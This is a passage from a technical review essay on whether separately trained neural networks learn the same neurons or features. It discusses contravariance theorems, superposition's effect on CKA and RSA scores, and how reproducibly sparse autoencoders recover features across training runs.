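$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b).$$

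Every neuron has a perfect partner by the theorem's standard, with a factor of −1. But a neuron and its partner are never active on the same input, so a study that correlated their outputs would find no match. The version of the theorem for softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, excludes this kind of cancellation by assumption.

To turn the result into a number, Yamins and Nayebi define $m$ as the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of the given architecture can solve the task to a given accuracy. If the layer has $d$ neurons, then

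$$\text{share of neurons that match} \ \ge\ \frac{m}{d}.$$

If the task requires at least 400 used neurons in a layer of 512, at least 78% of the layer's neurons must match. With the same requirement in a layer of 2,048, the guarantee falls to about 20%. More neurons may match than the bound guarantees, because every used neuron has a partner, including any beyond the 400 that the task requires.

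### Approximate agreement and zippering

Real networks never agree exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version that tolerates errors. Let $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ be the root-mean-square errors of the linear fits before and after the activation function, and let $W$ be the second network's weights between the two layers. The share of neurons that match with accuracy at least $\theta$ satisfies

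$$\text{share}_\theta \ \ge\ \frac{m}{d} - \frac{\big(\lVert W\rVert\,\omega_1 + \omega_2\big)^2}{\kappa_\theta^2\, d}.$$

The constant $\kappa_\theta$ depends on the required accuracy and on the set of networks considered, such as all those whose weights stay below some limit. If $m$ is 400, the guarantee disappears once the combined error in the large brackets reaches 20 times $\kappa_\theta$, however wide the layer is. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate the constant for any real architecture. The formula shows that neurons must eventually match if the errors keep shrinking, but it can't yet convert a measured linear score, such as those of Kapoor and colleagues, into a number of matching neurons.

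The argument so far assumes linear agreement at two adjacent layers. A second theorem derives that agreement from agreement at the last layer. Suppose that two networks of the same depth are weakly aligned at their last layer and are minimal, which roughly means that no neurons in any layer could be deleted or merged. The last layer is then the same function written in two ways, each as a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons. Apart from rare exceptions, minimal networks can write that function in only one way, so the neurons in the previous layer must match. That layer is therefore aligned too, and the same step applies to the layer before it. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering.

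Here too, errors weaken the guarantee, and they can grow at every step. If $e$ is the error at the last layer and $L_\ell$ limits how much an error can grow in passing back through layer $\ell$, the share of matching neurons in an earlier layer with $d$ neurons is at least

$$1 - \frac{e^2 \prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2 d}.$$

If errors can double at each of five steps, the layer has 512 neurons, and $\theta$ is 0.9, the formula gives a guarantee only when $e$ is below about 0.07.

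The name comes from an observation by Thobani and colleagues (2025), whose results Yamins and Nayebi reproduce. In networks similar to AlexNet, trained on ImageNet from different random starts, linear agreement was high before each activation function, dropped after it, and recovered in the next layer. The drop suggests that many neurons in these networks match poorly, or match only with a negative factor. Neurons that match up to a positive factor before a ReLU still match after it, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for positive $\alpha$. Yamins and Nayebi interpret the drop as a sign that the networks use their nonlinear units, but two identical networks would use theirs just as much and show no drop.

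The paper's evidence comes from published experiments like this one, and it leaves a direct comparison between its bounds and trained networks to future work. Some of the studies it reviews support the general idea. For example, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more similar across random initializations, but made their weights more different. However, similar dynamics do not show that individual neurons match.

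### Does the choice of measure stop mattering?

Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the search for the right similarity measure is "a bit moot", because on hard tasks agreement under even the most permissive measure implies agreement under the strictest. This implication holds only if trained networks are close to minimal, the task uses most of each layer, and the networks agree closely enough for the bounds to apply.

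Nobody has measured $m$ for a large network. Yamins and Nayebi expect $m/d$ to be moderate or high, partly because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use their extra capacity. That is a reasonable guess, but a wider layer can improve performance even if no fixed share of its neurons is necessary. The 25 directions that preserved accuracy in Raghu and colleagues' experiment don't determine $m$ either, because $m$ counts neurons and each direction combined many of them.

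Even minimal networks can differ if the task allows more than one solution. A standard example is XOR, in which a network must output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Network G has neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, and adds them. Network H has neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, and subtracts twice the second from the first.

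| Input | Correct output | G, neuron 1 | G, neuron 2 | H, neuron 1 | H, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Both networks are always right, and neither could solve the task with fewer neurons, since a single ReLU neuron isn't enough. But G responds identically to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which H separates, and H responds identically to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which G separates, so no map, linear or not, turns either network's responses into the other's. The theorems don't apply because they require the networks to agree over a continuous range of inputs, and at (0.5, 0.5) G outputs 0 while H outputs 1. A harder task with more data leaves less room for such differences, but a finite training set never specifies the function everywhere.

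In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), Theiss, Saxe and colleagues found that gradient descent produced six distinct two-neuron ReLU networks that solve XOR. The networks formed two families, and the similarities between inputs in one family were nearly uncorrelated with those in the other.

Their main result concerns networks that compute exactly the same function for every input. For networks with one hidden layer, Theiss and colleagues show that a broad class of changes to the weights, all of which preserve the function, affect the hidden activity in only three basic ways:

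- Addition introduces further neurons whose effects on the output are zero or cancel out.
- Duplication copies a neuron and divides its outgoing weights among the copies.
- Scaling multiplies a neuron's response and adjusts its outgoing weights to compensate.

Each neuron adds to the table of similarities between inputs, even if the output doesn't depend on that neuron. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and we add a third that is uncorrelated with both, has ten times the variance of either, and has outgoing weights of zero. The output doesn't change, but linear CKA between the old layer and the new one is only 0.14. The more spare neurons a network has, the more its geometry can change in this way, so the range of possible scores widens with overparameterisation. Theiss and colleagues also constructed the opposite case, in which networks that compute different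 functions have highly correlated similarity tables.

These results conflict less with the contravariance theorems than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Theiss and colleagues show that all such changes preserve the features a function depends on, up to scaling and duplication, which is close to what Yamins and Nayebi prove about used neurons. The disagreement is about geometry, and it arises even without spare neurons. Scaling alone can change the geometry of a minimal ReLU network while every neuron still has a perfect match, as in networks D and F.

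Yamins and Nayebi accept this point for RSA and CKA. Citing Theiss and colleagues, they divide the table of similarities into a core that the task determines and a remainder that it doesn't. The remainder can dominate an ordinary RSA score, so they propose procedures to remove it before comparing networks. The choice of measure therefore matters for the uncorrected scores that most studies report. They also cite a comparison by Soni and colleagues (2024), in which linear regression, RSA and CKA ranked models similarly but not identically, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.73 between the measures.

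Theiss and colleagues restrict the geometry by considering only the smallest-weight networks that compute a given function. Under certain conditions, these networks all have the same geometry, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Penalising large weights during training pushes networks towards the smallest weights, but doesn't guarantee that they reach them.

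### The residual stream of a transformer

The kink argument depends on an activation function that acts on each neuron separately, and a transformer's residual stream has none. Yamins and Nayebi prove that their result cannot extend to the residual stream. After almost any change of axes of the kind Elhage and colleagues described, an idealised transformer still has perfect weak alignment with the original, but no coordinate in one is a multiple of any coordinate in the other.

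The theorem also extends to other parts of the transformer. MLP neurons have an activation function, so the ones in use must match under the same kind of conditions as before. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, must also match, but only in which tokens they attend to and what they output, because their internal coordinates can change freely. The result for heads also assumes that no head's work is divided among several heads in the other model.

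Zippering through a transformer yields weak alignment of the residual stream at every layer and matching neurons and heads in the branches that feed it. It needs extra conditions because layer normalisation rescales activity before each branch. Yamins and Nayebi construct two small residual layers whose outputs agree exactly even though no linear map relates their inputs. They show that such cases are exceptional among all possible weights, but they do not show that training avoids them.

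Kapoor and colleagues' results for vision transformers fit this account. Separately trained models agreed well under rotations and linear maps, but their permutation scores were no better on the original axes than on rotated ones. The researchers had measured the activity of a special token that collects information about the whole image. Yamins and Nayebi point out that this activity belongs to the residual stream, where their theory predicts no matching axes.

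Kapoor and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the activation function. ReLU outputs are never negative, and the only rotations that keep every possible non-negative pattern non-negative are permutations. They suggest that GELU, the smooth function used in vision transformers, leaves more freedom to rotate because it can output small negative values. The ReLU argument is weaker than it looks, because a network need not produce every possible pattern. If a layer only responds with (2, 1) and (1, 2), rotating both by ten degrees leaves all values positive. GELU also acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation generally changes what the next layer receives, as it does with ReLU.

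Experiments by Brown and colleagues suggest that the early layers fix the coordinates of the residual stream. They trained one model, copied its first blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second model from a new random start. Sharing just two blocks greatly increased agreement under reordering, both in a vision transformer and in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with a residual stream. It also made it easier to join the lower layers of one ConvNeXt model to the upper layers of the other without a connecting layer. But the residual stream may have some privileged axes, as Brown and colleagues mention earlier evidence that a few unusually strong features in language models line up with single coordinates.

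The two explanations of the vision transformer result make different predictions about neurons inside the MLP layers. Those neurons should match better than rotated axes do if the residual stream is responsible, but not if GELU is. GPT-2 also uses GELU, and Gurnee and colleagues found MLP neurons in it that recur far beyond the rotated baseline, which favours Yamins and Nayebi's residual stream explanation. But those neurons were a small minority, so nobody can yet infer from good linear agreement between two language models that most of their neurons match. The small number doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models need not be minimal or closely aligned, and the study's threshold was strict.

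## How mixing across neurons hides shared features

Yamins and Nayebi's theorems assume that two networks agree up to a linear map. Networks in superposition can represent the same features without being related by a linear map, as in the earlier example with dogs, cars and trees. With thousands of features, this could cause neuron matching, RSA, CKA and regression all to give low scores to networks whose features are identical.

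### Neurons that mix different features

Let $z$ be the list of an input's $n$ feature values, most of which are zero. A layer has only $m$ neurons, fewer than the $n$ features. In the simplest model of superposition, each neuron is a fixed weighted sum of the features, so two networks with the same features respond with

$$y = Az \qquad\text{and}\qquad y' = Bz.$$

Each row of $A$ or $B$ contains one neuron's weights, called its mixing vector, and each column is the direction that represents one feature. The two networks differ only in these weights.

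Longon, Klindt and Khosla use this model in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* to work out what happens to neuron matching. They assume that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlation between neuron $i$ in one network and neuron $j$ in the other is then the cosine of the angle between their mixing vectors:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{a_i\cdot b_j}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}.$$

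The one-to-one matching score is the average of these cosines under the best pairing. It reaches 1 only if both networks use the same mixing vectors, apart from order and scale.

Suppose a neuron in one network responds to a single feature, and its best match in the other network mixes that feature equally with two more. The mixing vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so the correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. An equal mixture of ten features would lower it to about 0.32.

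In a second example, each neuron in one network combines two features (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), while the other network's neurons combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Each neuron shares one of its two features with its best partner, so the correlation is 0.5. But if each neuron weights its two features equally, this low score partly reflects a real difference. The first network responds identically to features 1 and 2, so its later layers can't distinguish them, whereas the second network's can. To keep features distinguishable, a network must give each one its own direction, for instance by spreading it over a different combination of neurons.

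### Why measures of geometry fall too

RSA and CKA don't pair neurons, but Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Representational Alignment of Neural Systems in Superposition*, show that mixing lowers their scores as well. For two inputs with features $z_s$ and $z_t$, the inner product of the first network's responses is

$$(Az_s)\cdot(Az_t) = z_s^\top G_A\, z_t, \qquad G_A = A^\top A.$$

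The Gram matrix $G_A$ contains the inner products between all pairs of feature directions. If the directions were perpendicular and equally long, two inputs would have similar representations only to the extent that they shared features. With more features than neurons, some directions can't be perpendicular, so two inputs with no features in common can have similar representations.

Linear CKA compares the two networks' tables of inner products, $K_A$ and $K_B$. For $d$ inputs, its numerator is

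$$\mathrm{tr}(K_AK_B)=\sum_{s} z_s^\top G_A\Big(\sum_t z_tz_t^\top\Big)G_B\, z_s \;\approx\; d^2\,\mathrm{tr}(G_AG_B).$$

The last step assumes uncorrelated features with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With many inputs, the inner sum is then close to $d$ times the identity matrix, and the outer sum simplifies in the same way. The same steps apply to the denominator, which gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_AG_B)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G_A^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(G_B^2)}}.$$

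The score depends only on how each network arranges its features, not on the features themselves. Liu and colleagues derive the same formula for a version of RSA that correlates inner products instead of ranking distances. Rotating a network's neurons leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, so rotation alone can't explain a low score here.

To see how low the score can fall, suppose that every weight in $A$ and $B$ is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected score follows in three steps:

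1. The numerator $\mathrm{tr}(G_AG_B)$ is the sum of the squared inner products between all $m^2$ pairs of mixing vectors, one from each network. Each square has an expected value of $n$, so the total is $m^2n$.
2. The sum $\mathrm{tr}(G_A^2)$ pairs the mixing vectors within one network. The $m(m-1)$ pairs of different vectors again contribute $n$ each, but every vector also pairs with itself and contributes $n(n+2)$. The total is $mn(m+n+1)$.
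3. Dividing the first total by the second gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] \approx \frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, the expected score is 100/1,101, or about 0.09, although the features are identical.

Regression does hardly better. Weighted sums of the first network's neurons can reproduce only the part of each mixing vector in $B$ that lies in the span of those in $A$. That span covers $m$ of the $n$ dimensions, so random mixing gives an average explained variance ($R^2$) of about $m/n$. The formulas give these values for 1,000 features:

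| Neurons in each network | Expected linear CKA | Expected $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last row has a neuron for every feature, but CKA is still only 0.50 because random directions overlap even when there is room for perpendicular ones. So the low scores come partly from the assumption of random mixing, not from superposition alone.

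Liu and colleagues checked the formulas in simulations with 1,000 features, with 2 to 64 active on each input, using 200 pairs of random matrices for each layer width. RSA, CKA and regression scores closely followed the predictions and fell steadily as the number of neurons decreased. They expect measures of nearest neighbours to be less affected, because linear projections are continuous, but leave the analysis to future work. Continuity alone doesn't preserve nearest neighbours, since even the simple stretch from network D to network F turned an input's farthest neighbour into its nearest.

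### When less overlap gives a higher score

If mixing lowered all scores equally, they would still rank pairs of networks correctly. Liu and colleagues show that the ranking can also be wrong. Suppose that two networks represent $l$ features each and share a fraction $u$ of them. Only the shared features contribute to $\mathrm{tr}(G_AG_B)$, so repeating the calculation with $m_A$ and $m_B$ neurons gives

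$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] \approx u\,\sqrt{\frac{m_A}{m_A+l+1}\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_B+l+1}}.$$

The score is the true overlap multiplied by a factor that depends on compression. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues compared a network of about 450 neurons with others of 150 to 450 neurons. Each network represented 1,000 features, about 5% of which were active at a time. According to the formula, a 150-neuron network with exactly the same features scores 0.20, while a 450-neuron network that shares only 70% of the features scores 0.22. At every level of sparsity tested, the simulations also produced cases where a network that shared fewer features scored higher.

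When widths and feature counts are fixed, the score still rises with the overlap, so the problem arises when researchers compare networks that compress their features to different degrees. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker compression could help explain why larger models look more similar. This explanation would require the number of features to grow more slowly than the number of neurons, which nobody has established.

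### When sparse recovery restores the match

The low scores need not mean that either network has lost information. With fewer neurons than features, infinitely many lists of feature values produce the same activity, but usually only one of them is very sparse. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, finds it by choosing the list with the smallest total absolute value:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_{z}\ \lVert z\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad Az = y.$$

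This recovers every input with at most $k$ active features if $A$ has the restricted isometry property, which means it nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. Two different lists that each have at most $k$ active features differ in at most $2k$ places. If $A$ nearly preserves the length of that difference, it can't map both lists to the same activity.

Random Gaussian matrices very probably have this property once the number of neurons exceeds a constant times $k\ln(n/k)$. The exact constant is unknown, so Liu and colleagues use $k\ln(n/k)$ itself as a rough threshold, which is about 110 neurons for 32 active features out of 1,000. At 110 neurons, CKA would be only 0.10. But if sparse recovery works in both networks, it returns the same features from each, and Longon and colleagues show that the matching score between the recovered features is then 1.

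Recovering the features can also be impossible. In one of the networks with dogs, cars and trees, the feature directions were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), which add up to zero, so a photograph of all three would produce the same activity as a photograph of none. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a similar arrangement to show that there may be no decoder that can recover the features, even when their directions are well separated. Liu and colleagues accept that a low score reflects a real difference when one network can't separate its features.

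The guarantee applies to a decoder that solves an optimisation problem for every input. An SAE's encoder is much simpler, although its nonlinear step helps. In an example from Shi and colleagues, one neuron stores two sparse features. A linear readout recovers at most half of each feature's variance, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it as the features become sparser. But this example doesn't establish how many neurons an SAE needs in general.

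A more serious gap is that compressed sensing requires knowing the mixing matrix, which nobody knows for a trained network, so an SAE has to learn the directions and the feature values together. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which the data determine both, up to natural symmetries such as the order of the features. Under those conditions, any method that enforces the required sparsity and reconstructs the data will find the original features.

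SAEs can fall well short of this even on artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. Three other SAE designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

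### Tests on toy models and image networks

Longon and colleagues first tested their account on small networks with known features. They generated 64 features, each active 10% of the time, and trained pairs of networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons to compress and rebuild them. The two networks in each pair started from different random weights. For the features that both networks represented, almost every neuron's mixing vector had a best match below 0.5 in the other network, so the two networks had learned to mix the features differently.

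They then trained a separate TopK SAE on each network and compared the latents by soft matching. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, and the score between their latents approached 1. The latents also matched the true features better than the neurons did.

For larger networks, Longon and colleagues used pairs of ResNet50 and vision transformer (ViT) classifiers trained on ImageNet from different random starts. The table compares the soft-matching score between SAE latents with the score between neurons:

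| Networks compared | Score between latents, relative to neurons |
|---|---|
| Toy models, 8 neurons | lower |
| Toy models, 16 and 32 neurons | much higher |
| ResNet50, intermediate layer | lower |
| ResNet50, deep layer | higher |
| ViT, intermediate layer | higher |
| ViT, deep layer | higher, with a larger gain |

Longon and colleagues attribute the drop in the smallest toy models to how few features the two networks shared. For ResNet50's intermediate layer, they suggest that the features were simple and already well separated, so the SAE's errors did more harm than good. That is plausible, but they had no independent measure of superposition in that layer, so the theory could explain either a rise or a fall.

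The ViT result is also weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. Longon and colleagues recorded the outputs of MLP blocks, which go into the residual stream, where features need not line up with individual coordinates. The coordinates would therefore match poorly even if every feature had its own perpendicular direction, and an SAE could raise the score just by undoing this rotation.

Regression generally predicted one network's neurons better from the other network's latents than from the other network's neurons. Using latents instead of neurons also improved predictions of activity in one person's visual cortex by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the ViT, with similar patterns in three other people. But predicting latents from latents worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons in every case except the 32-neuron toy models. If both SAEs had recovered the same features, latent-to-latent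 predictions should have been almost perfect. Longon and colleagues blame reconstruction errors in both SAEs and spurious or redundant latents. SAE dictionaries also vary between training runs, which would lower the score even if both SAEs were trained on the same network.

Liu and colleagues used a different design for 630 pairs of layers from DINO, an image model trained without labels, and CLIP, which learns from images and captions. For each pair, they trained two TopK SAEs together on 40,000 photographs and measured agreement by regression on 10,000 others. With encoders $E_a$ and $E_b$ and decoders $D_a$ and $D_b$, training minimised

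$$\sum_{i,j\in\{a,b\}} \mathrm{MSE}\big(y_i,\ D_i\,\mathrm{TopK}(E_j\,y_j)\big).$$

When $i$ and $j$ differ, the latents from one layer have to rebuild the activity of the other, so training directly rewards agreement. If the latents agree on new photographs, the two layers must have something in common, but separately trained SAEs might not have found the same latents.

### Unequal features and related mixtures

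The figure of 0.09 depends on features that are uncorrelated and equally variable. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, provide a way to relax this assumption. They study brain recordings, in which researchers observe only some of the neurons, but their test case has the same mathematical form as random mixing. For two recordings with $m$ neurons each and a true CKA of 1, their approximation gives

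$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{m}{m+\gamma-1}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the uncorrelated directions of feature space. The number $\gamma$ is an effective count of dimensions. With 1,000 equally variable features it is 1,000, and 100 neurons again score 0.09. If a few strong directions reduce $\gamma$ to 50, the score rises to 0.67.

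In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) randomly projected the activity of a trained ResNet18 onto smaller numbers of neurons. The strongest directions stayed close to their originals, while weaker ones blended with one another, and more of them blended as the number of neurons fell. Random mixing should therefore hide weak features much more than strong ones in realistic layers.

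Chun and colleagues also correct CKA for the limited number of neurons. Their estimator doesn't require extracting features, and it returned about 1 for two random mixtures of the same signals. Under Liu and colleagues' model of partial overlap, the quantity it estimates is exactly $u$, so the estimator would also remove the rank inversion. But the correction treats neurons as random samples, and training doesn't guarantee that they are.

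The other doubtful assumption is that networks mix their features in unrelated ways. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on it, and Longon and colleagues raise the possibility that networks converge on similar mixtures. The privileged axes that Khosla and Williams found in image classifiers suggest that they do, as do Kapoor and colleagues' permutation scores, which reached 0.79 between two ResNet50 networks. If 100 neurons randomly mixed 1,000 equally strong features, a neuron would correlate with its best match at only about 0.08. Image classifiers must therefore compress less than this, have a few dominant features, or mix their features in related ways. The model shows that superposition can hide shared features, but 0.09 is not an estimate of its effect in real networks.

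### Whether the autoencoder creates the similarity

Longon and colleagues concede that an SAE might construct new representations instead of separating existing features. Both SAEs receive activity produced by the same photographs, so they could learn the same regularities in the photographs even if the networks used different features.

Other studies support this concern. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the latents scored about as well for interpretability and reconstruction as those from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues restricted an SAE's directions to stay close to their random starting values. This SAE scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, while an unrestricted SAE scored 0.90 and 0.72. Latents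 that look meaningful are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a network uses.

Longon and colleagues used SAEs with random weights as a control, to test whether extra dimensions and sparsity alone raise the score. A stronger control would train SAEs on two untrained networks and measure how well their latents match. Only a score above that one would suggest that the trained networks had learned the same features.

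SAEs did not raise the score at ResNet50's intermediate layer or in regression between latents, which is some evidence against the rival explanation that they impose similarity on any activity. The toy models provide better evidence, because their true features are known and the latents resemble them. For the image networks, the tests can't yet distinguish hidden agreement from agreement that the SAE adds.

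Liu and colleagues hold that RSA, CKA and regression correctly compare raw activity but can't distinguish a difference in features from a difference in arrangement. They don't conclude that the measures are "flawed in their construction". I think they are right, and the arrangement can itself matter. When 100 neurons randomly mix 1,000 equally variable features, weighted sums of the neurons reproduce on average only a tenth of each feature's variance, and a different part of it in each network. A CKA of 0.09 therefore accurately describes how little of the same information a linear readout can get from both layers, but it doesn't show that the networks represent different features.

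## Matching features from separately trained dictionaries

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same network differ in many of their latents. SAEs don't undo superposition perfectly, so two networks with the same features can yield different latents, and counting matches isn't enough to test the feature claim. Researchers first need to measure how much SAEs trained on a single network differ, because any comparison between networks will include that difference.

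### How researchers pair latents

After training an SAE on each network, researchers can pair the latents either by their activity or by their directions.

Pairing features by activity relies on correlations over shared inputs, as neuron matching does. In an early example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) compared SAE features from two one-layer language models and found features active on the same concepts in both. For language models, the simplest version of this method requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

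Pairing by direction matches two latents if the cosine between their decoder directions is high. It takes less compute than pairing by activity and needs no inputs, but it works only within one network, because the coordinates of two networks are unrelated and may differ in number. Within a network, the two criteria usually agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared two SAEs trained on GPT-2 and found that, among latents with a cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variance in how similar their activity was.

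### Two dictionaries for one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the disagreement directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest average cosine, once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder weights. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

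Both runs used the same network, so the activations were identical, and one-to-one neuron matching, CCA and CKA would all give a perfect score. The 58% of latents that had no match in the Pythia experiment therefore can't reflect a difference in what the network represents.

The threshold is far above chance. Pythia 160M has 768 dimensions in this layer, and the best of 32,768 random directions would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.15. The cosines fell into two clusters, one high and one low, so most latents had either a close counterpart or nothing similar. The proportion barely changed when latents were allowed to share partners.

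With seven more seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). Recurrence rates must therefore vary widely between latents, from almost never to almost every time. The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as seeds were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero.

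Several choices in training affected the overlap:

- Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and so did TopK SAEs that kept more latents active for each input.
- Longer training increased the overlap.
- SAEs trained with a penalty on total activity, including the simple ReLU design, overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose also asked a language model to describe each latent and scored how well the description identified the text that activated it. Latents found by more SAEs scored higher on average, but some unmatched ones scored very well, so a clear description doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same latent. One unmatched latent, with a score of 0.87 out of 1, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE responded to single characters or short groups of characters inside words,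 and the cosine between the two was 0.10.

### Which latents recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, again changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. About 52% of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%.

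The different same-network rates are easier to understand beside the methods that produced them:

| Study | Network | SAE | Criterion for a match | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | TopK, 32,768 latents | encoder and decoder, same partner | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 latents | encoder and decoder, same partner | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK, 16,384 latents | decoder only, any partner | about 75% |
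| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | ReLU, several sizes | decoder only, any partner | 94% |

All four rows use a cosine threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose attribute the very high rates in earlier studies to smaller dictionaries and the ReLU design. Gerasimov and colleagues confirm the effect of the ReLU design in one layer. They compared a ReLU SAE with a TopK SAE that had about the same number of active latents. The ReLU SAE had a larger share of stable latents (81%), but it explained only 83% of the variance in the layer's activity, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

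Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The descriptions of unstable latents more often referred to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for the difference in frequency by removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Even so, removing the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less.

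The unstable latents still shared structure across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions spanned by the unstable latents in each run, and these directions described the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those of the same run. The spanned subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, so even a random subspace of that size would capture much of any direction. The similar fit within and across runs is therefore better evidence of shared structure than the overlap alone.

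Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by simulating activity in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane can be divided into directions in many ways, and each run produced a different division. In such a case, the feature claim fails between two dictionaries while the subspace claim holds. The simulation doesn't establish that all unstable latents in language models arise this way.

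More training reduced the unstable share only to a point. It levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights. The stable share collapsed over a wide range of thresholds, although the latents could still receive high interpretability scores. The collapse weakens, but does not remove, the concern that SAEs create the similarity themselves. If regularities in the text alone determined the latents, separate runs should have produced matching latents on the untrained model too. However, a trained network may pass on those regularities more strongly than a random one does.

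### The arrangement of paired latents

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, accept that different SAEs find many different latents. They propose that the latents which do correspond have a similar arrangement in both models. To test this, they proceed as follows:

1. Pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity correlates with it most.
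2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs with no keyword in common among their top tokens, and pairs in which several latents share a partner.
3. Put the decoder directions of the remaining pairs into two matrices, with partners in the same row.
4. Compare the matrices using SVCCA and RSA, then repeat the comparison with randomly shuffled pairs.

In earlier uses of these measures, each row was the response to one input, but here each row is a latent, so the measures compare the arrangement of features rather than inputs. The method combines several levels of comparison, first matching individual features and then comparing the subspaces and geometry of their directions.

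The filters typically kept about 20% of the pairs. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70 and the RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for random pairs.

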